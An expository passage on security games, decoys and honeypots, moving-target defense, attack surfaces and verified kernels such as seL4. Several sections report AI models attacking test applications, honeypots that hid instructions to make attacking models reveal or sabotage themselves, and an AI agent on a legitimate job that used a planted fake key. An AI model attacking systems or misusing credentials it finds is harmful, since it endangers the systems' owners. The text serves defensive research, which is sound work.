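Suppose a receptionist at the clinic would gain 6 from reading the minister's file and 4 from reading a neighbor's, and gains nothing if the clinic audits the file. The clinic can audit only one of the two. Without punishment, this is the same problem as the guard with two targets, and the receptionist can expect to gain 2.4. If the receptionist instead loses 5 when caught, the clinic can audit the minister's file 55 percent of the time and the neighbor's 45 percent. Reading either file then loses the receptionist 0.05 on average, so one audit is enough to deter both. The clinic could even publish these odds, since Blocki and colleagues designed the method to work when employees know them.

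*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to organizations with several auditors who can each inspect only some records, such as managers who check only their own staff. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) develops further audit policies but leaves open how well they work when an audit can miss a violation.

Misses matter a great deal in computing because detectors are far from perfect. If the guard in the two-target game misses half of the attacks at the guarded target, the best plan is to spend 80 percent of the time at the first target, and the defender concedes 3.6. Most of the benefit of randomizing is then lost, since a perfect guard who never moved would concede only 4.

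A company that can't closely inspect all its network traffic can also randomize which connections it examines. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if both sides choose at once and neither randomizes, there may be no stable outcome. In the two-target game there is none, because the attacker goes to the unguarded target, the guard follows, and the attacker moves back. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers where to place sensors and when to use them. It builds on a finding like the one by Korzhyk and colleagues, that committing first and choosing simultaneously can lead to the same solution when neither side sees the other's actual choice. Researchers have also used security games to place honeypots, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety* (2026) proposes using such games to allocate oversight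 of AI systems.

### When the assumptions fail

With the equalizing method's 60 percent split, the defender loses an average of 2.4 whichever target the attacker prefers, so misjudging the attacker's preferences matters less than misjudging the damage. If an attack on the second target would actually cause a loss of 8, the same split loses an average of 4.8 there, while the right one would lose about 3.4. ARMOR also requires estimates of what attackers want, because in its model even a failed attack may bring them useful publicity. PROTECT's first version avoided this by treating the attacker's gain as equal to the defender's loss.

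A defender also can't assign a guard to a target that isn't on the list, such as a flaw that nobody on the defender's side has found. Any inspection schedule based on the builders' plans would have missed the shortcut in AISI's Zero Energy range.

An attacker who can see where the guard is today is a bigger problem for the method than one who doesn't watch at all. Against such an attacker, the 60 percent split concedes 4 on days when the guard is at the first target and 6 on other days, an average of 4.8. Keeping the guard at the first target permanently would concede only 4. The designers of PROTECT left attackers with this kind of real-time surveillance to future work. An intruder already inside a network may be able to check which machines are running monitoring software.

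The figures are the same for an attacker who can hit both targets at once. Randomizing works by making the attacker's choice harder, and this attacker doesn't have to choose. Korzhyk and colleagues found that many of their results no longer hold when the attacker can hit several targets. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Someone who attacks the first target every day, and loses nothing by failing, has a 92 percent chance of succeeding within five days.

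*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) assumes instead that both sides divide their resources among several types of attack, and that the defender is only as secure as the weakest link. This is closer to the original slogan, and the paper calculates limits on how well the defender can do.

The one-attack model is a poor fit for software on the internet. Many criminals scan the same servers at once, and each can try every flaw they know on every server they can reach. If the clinic has left a flaw unpatched, all of them can use it at any hour, and most risk very little by trying.

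A patch also differs from a guard because using it on one target doesn't leave another unprotected. The clinic would gain nothing by installing it on only 60 percent of days, and a filter that blocks one malicious request can usually check all the others too. But people's time is still scarce, so somebody has to decide which alerts to investigate, which records to audit and which part of a program to examine next. Randomizing those decisions helps most against someone like the receptionist, who has to pick a target, can't see what the clinic will check this week, and could be fired if caught.

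## Decoys and moving targets

Random patrols keep an attacker guessing which target has a guard. A defender can also add decoys to hide which targets are real, or move the real targets to hide where they are.

In August 1986, an accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California couldn't balance its books because an intruder had added an account without a billing address. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the laboratory, and his colleagues decided to watch the intruder instead of shutting him out. They attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded every key he pressed. Unlike the tiger team on Multics, he couldn't edit the record or detect the printers. Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, recounts that over ten months the man tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military bases and defense contractors. He got into more than 30, and hardly anyone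 else noticed him.

Stoll's team traced the intruder to a city in Germany, but he never stayed connected long enough for technicians to find his telephone line. So the team wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defense program, and put them on an obscure computer with an alarm attached. The intruder found them and spent more than an hour reading, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. The memos also mentioned further documents, available by mail from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her asking for classified information. Only a person who had seen the memos, or heard about them from the intruder, could have known her name, and Stoll concluded that he was watching attempted espionage.

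### Objects with no legitimate use

A honeypot is a decoy system or record with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Some honeypots are whole fake computers, while others are planted records, called honeytokens. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) lists configuration files, logs, databases and invoices among the records a defender can fake, and reports that chatbots show promise at writing them. Britain's NCSC also includes "breadcrumbs", according to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*. These are traces that lead an intruder toward a decoy, such as a note of its address.

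In 2013, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed fake passwords, which they called honeywords. Suppose the clinic stores 20 passwords for each employee, one real and 19 invented, and keeps the record of which is real on a separate machine. A thief who steals the password file and cracks all 20 still doesn't know which to use, and a random guess has a 95 percent chance of being wrong. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) explains that the use of a decoy password reveals that someone has cracked the file. But the fakes have to be as plausible as the real password. If 19 are strings of random letters and the twentieth is "Biscuit2019", the thief will guess correctly.

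Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem of real alarms getting lost among false ones. Suppose a clinic plants a fake record and has one intrusion a year. The intruder opens the record half the time, and an employee opens it by mistake once a year. The clinic then gets three alarms every two years, and one of the three is real. An ordinary detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm because it has to classify every event on the network, and almost none of those events involve the planted record.

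A decoy does nothing against an intruder who never touches it. If a network has 50 real machines and 5 decoys, an intruder who contacts 5 machines at random has a 61 percent chance of missing every decoy. With 50 decoys, the chance falls to 3 percent. A defender therefore needs many decoys or a good idea of where intruders will look.

### The Tularosa study

The most detailed evidence on whether decoys hinder skilled attackers comes from an experiment with professional red teamers. Its first report, *The Tularosa Study*, called it the largest of its kind. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed results for 123 of the 139 participants, after excluding sessions with problems such as a late start.

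Each tester had a day to explore a private copy of the same simulated network of 50 real computers. The researchers told them to act as a group of spies who had already gained a foothold, and to collect information without endangering later operations. For about half the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys, which looked like real computers to a scanning program but did nothing else, so every exploit against them failed. The researchers also told about half the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

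Several computers had a well-known Windows flaw that an exploit called EternalBlue could use. The table shows how the four groups did.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each tester reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts from EternalBlue attempts on real computers, on average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
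| EternalBlue success messages, whole group | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, whole group | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

Testers who faced decoys made much less progress. Six of them copied valuable files from a machine, compared with 13 of those without decoys, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Testers who faced decoys but were not warned about them received almost three times as many failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers kept retrying exploits that could never work and blamed themselves or their tools.

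Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. The most sensitive alarm responded to any contact, so a scan of the whole network was enough to trigger it. The timing is more useful, because it shows that a defender who was watching would have had time to respond. The first alarm came after an average of 21 minutes for testers without a warning and 12 minutes for those with one, while testers typically took more than two hours to aim their main attack tool at a real machine.

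When testers named a machine in a command, it was a decoy about 52 percent of the time. Half the machines were decoys, so this is roughly what one would expect from people who couldn't tell decoys from real machines. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys, complaining that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

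Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but the evidence is mixed. Testers who were warned went looking for the deception and set off more alarms, about 19,700 each compared with 12,100. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who weren't warned. The researchers interpret the fewer logins as a lack of progress, but the warned testers may have been warier of suspicious machines. The two groups also reported nearly the same number of successful exploits. The safer conclusion is that the warning didn't spoil the decoys, much as the guard in the two-target game could publish the odds without losing anything.

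The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on decoys that weren't there. One wrote, "This network was filled with deception," and described a day spent following false leads. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect the simulated network was too tidy. A real one has many oddities that a nervous intruder could mistake for traps.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, left out the comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the reported differences could be due to chance. The testers risked nothing by being careless, and most were used to having a week or more for such work. The study also used a lot of decoys, one for every real computer. These were very basic, though, and more elaborate ones might do better. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis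 (2026), in *Rouxii*, cite a separate experiment with 47 people in which deception made attackers about 22 percent less likely to identify a real weakness. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, summarizes a series of such experiments and concludes that decoys slow and confuse experienced red teamers.

### Deception in ordinary organizations

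Britain's NCSC has been testing whether decoys also work outside the laboratory. Its work involved 121 organizations, 14 companies that sell deception products, and 10 product trials, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Most of the organizations thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack. But few could measure the results, so the trials are better evidence that organizations like the idea of decoys than that decoys prevent break-ins. In *Beyond Guesswork*, Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) also consider methods for measuring deception underdeveloped.

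The NCSC's main warning was about upkeep. A badly configured decoy may miss intruders, give its owner false confidence or even open a way in. Somebody also has to update the decoys as the network changes. If the clinic replaces all its computers and forgets the fake one, an intruder could spot the decoy because it is the only machine running ten-year-old software.

Honeypot design also involves a trade-off between realism and safety, which Bridges (2025), in *SoK*, calls a long-standing paradox. A fake computer that lets intruders do more is more convincing and teaches the defender more about them, but it gives them more to misuse. Bridges found only incremental progress in practice from language models, which many people hoped could imitate a real computer without that risk.

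About 90 percent of the organizations preferred not to reveal that they used decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The NCSC thinks this secrecy may be a missed opportunity, because attackers who expect deception become less confident. The Tularosa study supports this only where decoys are present. The NCSC plans at least 5,000 honeypots on the British internet, 20,000 inside organizations' networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens, which would make decoys more common.

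### Decoys against AI intruders

Tularosa's decoys worked partly by frustrating people and making them doubt themselves. An AI attacker may not react the same way, though it still depends on what the network sends back. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes honeypots from late 2024 that hid instructions in their responses to make an attacking model reveal itself or sabotage its own work. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and newer designs rely more on fake files and services.

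Where the defender puts decoys matters a great deal. Ghifiardi had a small AI model attack a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked the real key to the records. The decoys, including a backup file with a fake key, were elsewhere on the site. In both runs with decoys, the model read the real key and exported the records within six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, changing only the debugging page.

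| Debugging page | Sessions in which the model exported the records | Sessions in which the system cut the model off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only removing the leak prevented the theft, while the fake key added an alarm. Without the middle row, the decoy would seem to have stopped the theft. The instructions specified which pages the model should look at, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether an intruder would find the bait unaided.

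*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) put the decoy beside a real flaw and had it respond to whatever the attacker did, but this helped only a little. Eight attack programs, each running on two models, broke into the real application in 46 of 48 attempts without the defense and 38 of 48 with it. Five of the eight prevented break-ins involved one cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two programs running on Claude models succeeded every time, and the models recognized the decoy as an attempt to steal their credentials.

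*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that had better results. In the paper's first tests, fixed decoys influenced fewer than one step in five on average across six models. AgentSnare instead uses a small language model to invent new files and records as the intruder explores. A separate program tracks everything invented so far, so that a password in one file still works on the fake database it belongs to. Half of the attackers' actions went to the decoys, and none of the 60 pairings of attacker and application led to a break-in within three tries.

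Both systems leave the real flaw within reach, so they work only while the attacker prefers the decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines decoys with a way of redirecting the attacker. Before any attack, an AI model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and credentials. When a visitor touches one, or sends an attack to a part of the site the model judged risky, a router directs all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker can then use a working exploit on the copy without harming the real application.

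Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defense and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of the 40 without the defense and none of the 31 that had a valid run with it. On 20 new applications, the defense cut ARTEX's successes from 15 to none. The defense did not remove the flaws or make them harder to exploit, and in about half of ARTEX's valid runs against the decoys, its exploit worked on the copy.

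Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the same visitors instead of sending them to the copy, so nobody can say how much the copy added. The router also has to act before the exploit arrives. It typically recognized ARTEX after five or six requests, but in one run it took 31,409, all of which happened to go to a page that didn't exist. An attacker who keeps changing addresses could look like a series of new visitors. If the clinic's router mistook a patient for an attacker, the patient would book an appointment on the copy, and the clinic would have no record of it.

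### Intruders who recognize decoys

None of these attackers had a guide to spotting honeypots. When Cordeiro and colleagues gave AI models one, the models correctly identified 97 percent of honeypots, up from 19 percent. They misidentified the real service as a fake in only 0.7 percent of cases. Models with and without the guide saw nearly the same evidence, but those without the guide usually didn't interpret it correctly.

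The test used popular free honeypots whose peculiarities researchers have published, so a decoy built for one organization should be harder to recognize. But many defenders don't update the popular ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet in which 27 percent had not been updated for at least 31 months. They also found flaws in some honeypots that let an intruder disable them or falsify their reports.

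Once an intruder recognizes a decoy, it no longer wastes their time, but it may already have served as an alarm, because an intruder usually has to contact a machine to find out that it is fake. An intruder who spots one decoy can also miss another. ARTEX identified something as a decoy or trap in its reports on ten runs, and in five of those reports it also presented another planted secret as genuine.

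In *These aren't the systems you're looking for*, a team at Lancaster University disguises real industrial control systems as crude honeypots so that skilled attackers will avoid them. This can work only while it is rare, because attackers would stop avoiding apparent honeypots if many of them were real systems.

AI also weakens the assumption that legitimate users leave decoys alone. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, an AI agent with a legitimate job and the correct key went to the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and was cut off. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence of an intruder, and responding with something easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. If the clinic lets an AI assistant search its files, it can no longer assume that whoever opens a planted record is an intruder.

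### Guessing where a program is in memory

Decoys add false information to what the attacker learns. Moving-target defense makes true information expire, by changing a system's addresses, layout or configuration.

Address-space randomization is a form of moving-target defense that protects programs with flaws like the one in the clinic's booking program. An attacker can enter an overlong name that overwrites the address the program will jump to next with the address of code that will run commands. If that code is at the same address on every server, one exploit works on all of them. Randomization puts it at a different address on each server, so the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

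Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this defense on a Linux web server with 65,536 possible layouts. Whenever a wrong guess crashed part of the server, the server restarted that part with the same layout, so the researchers could try the layouts one by one. Over ten trials, they took control in an average of 216 seconds.

An obvious improvement is to choose a new layout after every wrong guess, but it helps surprisingly little. With a fixed layout, the attacker can cross off each failure. The right answer is equally likely to be first, last or anywhere in between on a list of N, so the expected number of guesses is

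(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2,

or about 32,768. If the layout changes every time, crossing off failures is useless. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/N, and the expected number of guesses is N, or 65,536. Constant movement only doubles the work.

| Guesses | Chance of success, fixed layout | Chance of success, layout changes every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,554 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
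| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 196,608 | 100% | 95% |

The first row shows that movement makes almost no difference to an attacker who gets only a few guesses. Movement helps only by making the attacker repeat earlier mistakes, and early on there are few to repeat.

Doubling the number of possible layouts doubles the attacker's work, and a defender can do that many times. The server in the experiment was a 32-bit machine, which could have had at most about a million layouts without major changes. Finding the right one would have taken an hour on average. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines, which were then becoming common, to have at least 2<sup>40</sup> layouts, or about a trillion. At the speed of their attack, finding the right one would take about 115 years on average.

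Each wrong guess also causes a crash, which makes the attack easier to notice. But Shacham and colleagues doubted that watching for crashes would help much on the older machines. A program that shuts the server down after a few crashes lets anyone take the website offline by causing crashes, and in 2000 an hour offline reportedly cost Amazon about $180,000. If the program reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in two and a half days on average. The same limit would be more than enough to protect a server with a trillion possible layouts.

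### When movement helps more

An attacker who learns the layout doesn't have to guess. The software that Shacham and colleagues attacked moved each region of memory as a block, so one leaked address revealed every other address in that region, however many layouts were possible. A defender can also shuffle the contents of each region, but Monrose and Yao (2020) studied attacks that get around most of this shuffling by reading the program's memory while it runs and finding useful code there.

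Changing a system's layout helps much more against leaks than against guessing. An attacker can use leaked information about a fixed layout at any time, but if the layout changes every hour, that information is useless within the hour. Shacham and colleagues made the same point about frequent changes, and Monrose and Yao asked how short the interval must be to change the layout before an attack succeeds.

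The same reasoning applies to a whole network whose machines change addresses. Suppose an attack takes a hours, from first looking around to the last step that depends on what the intruder saw, and the network changes every T hours. An intruder who starts at a random moment finishes before the next change with probability

max(0, 1 − a/T).

| Network changes every | Attack takes 3 hours | Attack takes 45 minutes |
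| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 88% | 97% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 88% |
| 3 hours | 0% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 25% |

An intruder who runs out of time can start again after the change, so changes stop the attack only where the figure is zero and merely delay it elsewhere. Changing every three hours stops the slow intruder but not one who works four times as fast. Even an hourly change would often come too late, given the breakout times CrowdStrike measured.

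Movement therefore works best against attacks that are slow or that rely on old knowledge. An intruder may be using a network map copied last month or a list of addresses bought from another criminal. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, may carry a fixed address that is wrong on most of the machines it reaches. But movement can't hide what has to stay public. Patients need to find the clinic's booking page, so attackers can find it too.

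Changing machines' addresses is more useful when the network has decoys, because an intruder who has to explore again risks touching one each time. On a network with 50 real machines and 5 decoys, an intruder who contacts five machines has a 61 percent chance of missing every decoy. If two changes of address force the intruder to explore three times, the chance of missing every decoy all three times falls to 23 percent.

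All this movement makes work for the defender every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Shacham and colleagues note that randomized programs are harder to debug and support. They also describe an earlier proposal to rebuild programs periodically with new layouts, which interfered with security tools that raise an alarm when a program's files change. A clinic that moved its records server every hour would have to send its own software the new location each time, and an intruder who could read those messages could easily follow the server.

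## Having less to defend: smaller attack surfaces and verified cores

Moving the clinic's records server every hour doesn't remove any of its flaws. A defender can also try to have fewer flaws, or design the system so that only a small part has to be free of them. If that part is small enough to check completely, it may have no flaws left for an attacker to find.

### Counting the ways in

A system's attack surface consists of all the points where an outsider can send it input or act on it. On the clinic's booking server, these include the booking form, the staff login page and every network connection the server accepts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting such points instead of bugs.

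Some opportunities are more useful to an attacker than others. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) therefore weight each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. They keep separate totals for methods (parts of the program that an outsider can call), channels (ways to connect) and data items (such as files that an outsider can write and the system later reads).

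Suppose a method scores 8 for damage if it runs with full control of the server and 2 if it runs with limited rights. It scores 1 for effort if anyone can use it and 4 if it requires a staff login. The clinic removes one feature and limits the rights of another.

| Method | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking form (anyone, limited rights) | 2/1 = 2 | 2 |
| Photo upload (anyone, full control) | 8/1 = 8 | Removed |
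| Staff calendar (login, full control at first, then limited rights) | 8/4 = 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | 2.5 |

The total falls by 79 percent, but the booking form hasn't changed and still mishandles overlong names, so someone who knows about that flaw can get in as easily as before. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* proves that a larger surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks, but the proof doesn't establish how many of them would work. The scores for damage and effort are also matters of judgment.

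Still, most known flaws seem to be near the surface. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimated the attack surface of Windows 8 from records of what the system was running when it crashed. The estimated surface included 48.4 percent of the program files and 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities. This may be partly because people search hardest where programs crash. Nearly half of Windows is also still far too much code to check completely.

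### Ten years of qmail

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), Daniel Bernstein describes how he tried to have less to defend. In 1995 he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular program for delivering internet mail, so he wrote a replacement called qmail. By mid-1998, Sendmail had 232,188 words of code and qmail had 124,540. Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds of bugs, while Bernstein knew of four in the 1.0 versions of qmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later nobody had claimed the money, and he doubled the offer.

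Bernstein saw three ways to make progress: write code with fewer bugs per line, write less code, and trust less of it. He called code trusted if it could violate the user's security requirements by misbehaving. If trusted code has n lines and an average of b bugs per line, scattered at random, the chance that it has no bugs is about exp(−bn).

| Lines of trusted code | One bug per 1,000 lines | One bug per 100,000 lines |
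| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 1 in 22,000 |

A program has a high chance of being free of bugs only if it is both small and very well written. A small program of ordinary quality almost certainly has bugs, and so does a large program of very high quality.

Bernstein wrote less code by reusing what the operating system already did. Sendmail's own code for checking whether a user was allowed to read a file of delivery instructions had contained quite a few bugs. qmail instead started a small program under the user's own account, so the operating system made the check automatically. Bernstein also left features out because, as he wrote in his design rules, "Security holes can't show up in features that don't exist."

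One way to trust less code is to restrict what a program can do. Suppose a picture converter can only read one picture file and write one converted picture. An attacker who sends a malicious file may take over the program completely, but can then only choose what the converted picture looks like, which they could have done anyway by sending a different picture. Defenders don't have to find the converter's bugs, because those bugs no longer matter for security.

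Bernstein admitted that he hadn't done this with any part of qmail. He had divided it into separate programs with limited rights, but an attacker who took over the one that sent mail could still have stolen or altered everyone's outgoing mail. He credited qmail's security record to its small number of bugs. He called the principle of giving each program as few rights as possible "fundamentally wrong," because it limits the damage from a security hole without closing it. That judgment makes sense if the goal is a system with no holes. The clinic can't expect to reach that goal, so it still benefits if an intruder on the booking server gets only appointment times.

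qmail's record later turned out to depend on an assumption. In 2005 a researcher, Georgi Guninski, reported three flaws that appeared when qmail handled enormous amounts of data. Bernstein denied that they were a problem, because nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the part of qmail that receives mail. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) describes how the security company rediscovered the flaws 15 years later. The packages it examined did limit the memory of the receiving program, but none limited the memory of another program, which delivered mail to local users. By sending a message with a header line of nearly four gigabytes, Qualys could run commands as almost any user except the administrator.

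Bernstein replied that he ran every part of qmail with a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys wrote the next day that he blamed the operating system's startup scripts and so paid no reward. Whoever was to blame, the people running those packages had a mail server that outsiders could break into. The code had stayed small and nearly unchanged for two decades, but computers had gained enough memory to make an old mistake exploitable.

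### Removing a whole class of flaws

Some tools prevent every mistake of a given kind. The languages C and C++ allow flaws like the clinic's, in which a name can be too long for the space set aside for it. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks that each character fits and stops the program if it doesn't, so the same mistake causes an error message or a crash instead of giving an attacker control.

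Google has been writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual figure in the industry is about 70 percent. If Android once had 70 memory flaws for every 30 others, and the others stayed at 30, a share of 20 percent would mean about 8 memory flaws remained. But the share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common.

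The number of flaws per line is more informative. Google had about 5 million lines of Rust in Android and had found one potential memory vulnerability in it, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a small sample, but even if the true number were five or six, the rate would still be roughly 900 times lower than in the older code. Some of the difference may be because researchers have had many more years to search the older code.

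Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks, which they sometimes need to do to control hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or around 200,000 lines, is in these "unsafe" blocks. At the rate for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. The one Google found was in a program that decodes images. Android's memory manager surrounded the image data with forbidden areas, so writing past the data would have caused a crash before anyone could exploit the flaw.

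Because each release written in Rust adds fewer flaws, the team can also spend more of its time on the old ones.

Rust does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. If the clinic's website lets a patient see someone else's record by changing the number in the web address, the program is reading memory it is allowed to read, so it would have the same flaw in any language. Android still needs many security fixes. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, describes a critical flaw that let attackers run code on a phone without any action by its owner.

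### The part that has to be right

A system's trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts whose failure would break its security, whatever the other parts do. In an ordinary operating system, the TCB includes the whole kernel, because the kernel has complete control of the hardware.

The best-known rules for building a TCB come from a study that Schell, then an Air Force major, managed in 1972. Its main author was an American consultant, James Anderson, not the Cambridge professor who invented Paddy and Brian. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

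1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every attempt goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The second requirement makes the third harder to meet, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the mechanism. The study's example was a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But when a program asked the operating system to read a file, most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off. The whole operating system therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely.

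The three requirements don't cover everything that security depends on. The study assumed that the hardware works, that the system knows who each user is, and that other measures protect the building and the communication lines. Even a perfect reference monitor would let an intruder with the receptionist's password read every file the receptionist is allowed to read.

Bernstein's deeper objection was that a small monitor protects programs from one another but can't keep apart the data inside a single program. If a mail program handles all of a user's messages, a bug in it can let the sender of one message steal the others, however good the operating system is. The clinic's records program handles every patient's file, so it is part of the TCB for the patients' privacy, even though an operating-system designer would leave it out.

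### The seL4 proof

Researchers in Sydney came closest to the 1972 requirements with seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the few jobs that require full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, each isolated from the others.

In 2009 the team completed a proof that seL4's code behaves exactly as specified, as Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* describes. A computer checks every step of the proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proof took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools, and was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of code. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs have well over a million.

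A specification can be badly chosen, so the team also proved that seL4's specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another tool proves that the compiled program matches the code, which takes the compiler out of the TCB. If the assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, write outside its own memory or contain a mistake like the one in the booking form.

The assumptions include the correctness of a small amount of hand-written machine code, the code that starts the computer, and the hardware. As of March 2026, the proofs covered only machines using a single processor core and did not cover new features for controlling how much time each program gets. The proof of confidentiality was not yet complete for one widely used processor family.

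At a hacker conference in 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited visitors to try to take over a drone that used seL4. Nobody succeeded, according to Heiser. Like Bernstein's unclaimed reward, this is weak evidence of security, for the reason Schell and his colleagues gave when they criticized penetrate and patch.

DARPA had run a more informative test in an earlier program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software for Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, using seL4 to isolate its parts from one another. They then gave a red team six weeks and control of the part that handled the camera. The red team couldn't get from there to the rest of the helicopter. Because the red team started with the access most attackers would hope to gain from their one flaw, the test checked whether the isolation could contain an attacker.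 It did not show that the camera software was secure, but the design did not depend on that.

### What a small kernel would have contained

Nobody has rebuilt all of Linux around a microkernel, so Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, used past flaws to estimate the effect of doing so. They assessed what each of the 115 critical Linux kernel vulnerabilities recorded up to late 2017 would have done in a hypothetical microkernel system with the same features. Two of the researchers classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements.

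They judged the harm to a security-critical program that needed a network, file storage and a screen. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

| Effect in the imaginary system | Flaws | Share of 112 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Impossible only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only interrupt a service | 19 | 17% |
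| Attacker can still steal or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

A wireless device driver is an example of the first kind. In Linux, a malicious network message could make the driver overwrite the kernel's memory. In the imaginary system, the attacker would control only the driver, which the security-critical program doesn't use.

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer have been critical. But that figure includes the 43 flaws that would still let an attacker steal or alter data, which could be very serious for the clinic. Verification alone accounts for only 12 flaws. Most of the benefit comes from separating the parts, and the proof makes that separation reliable.

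The estimates also rely on the program being well designed. A flaw in the file system could reveal every stored file, but Biggs and colleagues counted this only as an interruption of service, because a careful program would encrypt its files with a key that the file system can't reach. They acknowledge that most current programs don't do this. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The researchers had a stake in the answer, since they work where seL4 was developed.

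One of the five flaws with no improvement was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed a connection that other chips also used. Through that connection, an attacker could replace the software that runs before the kernel starts, and so take control of even a verified kernel.

### AI and the cost of proof

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for all but very small programs. The effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification, because each new feature can interact with all the others. According to microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, verifying Linux is "completely out of the question." If Linux has 40 million lines of code and its specification is larger than seL4's by the same factor as its code, verifying it would take about 240 million person-years under the square rule. Splitting it into 4,700 pieces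 the size of seL4 would reduce this to about 52,000 person-years, but only if the pieces didn't interact at all.

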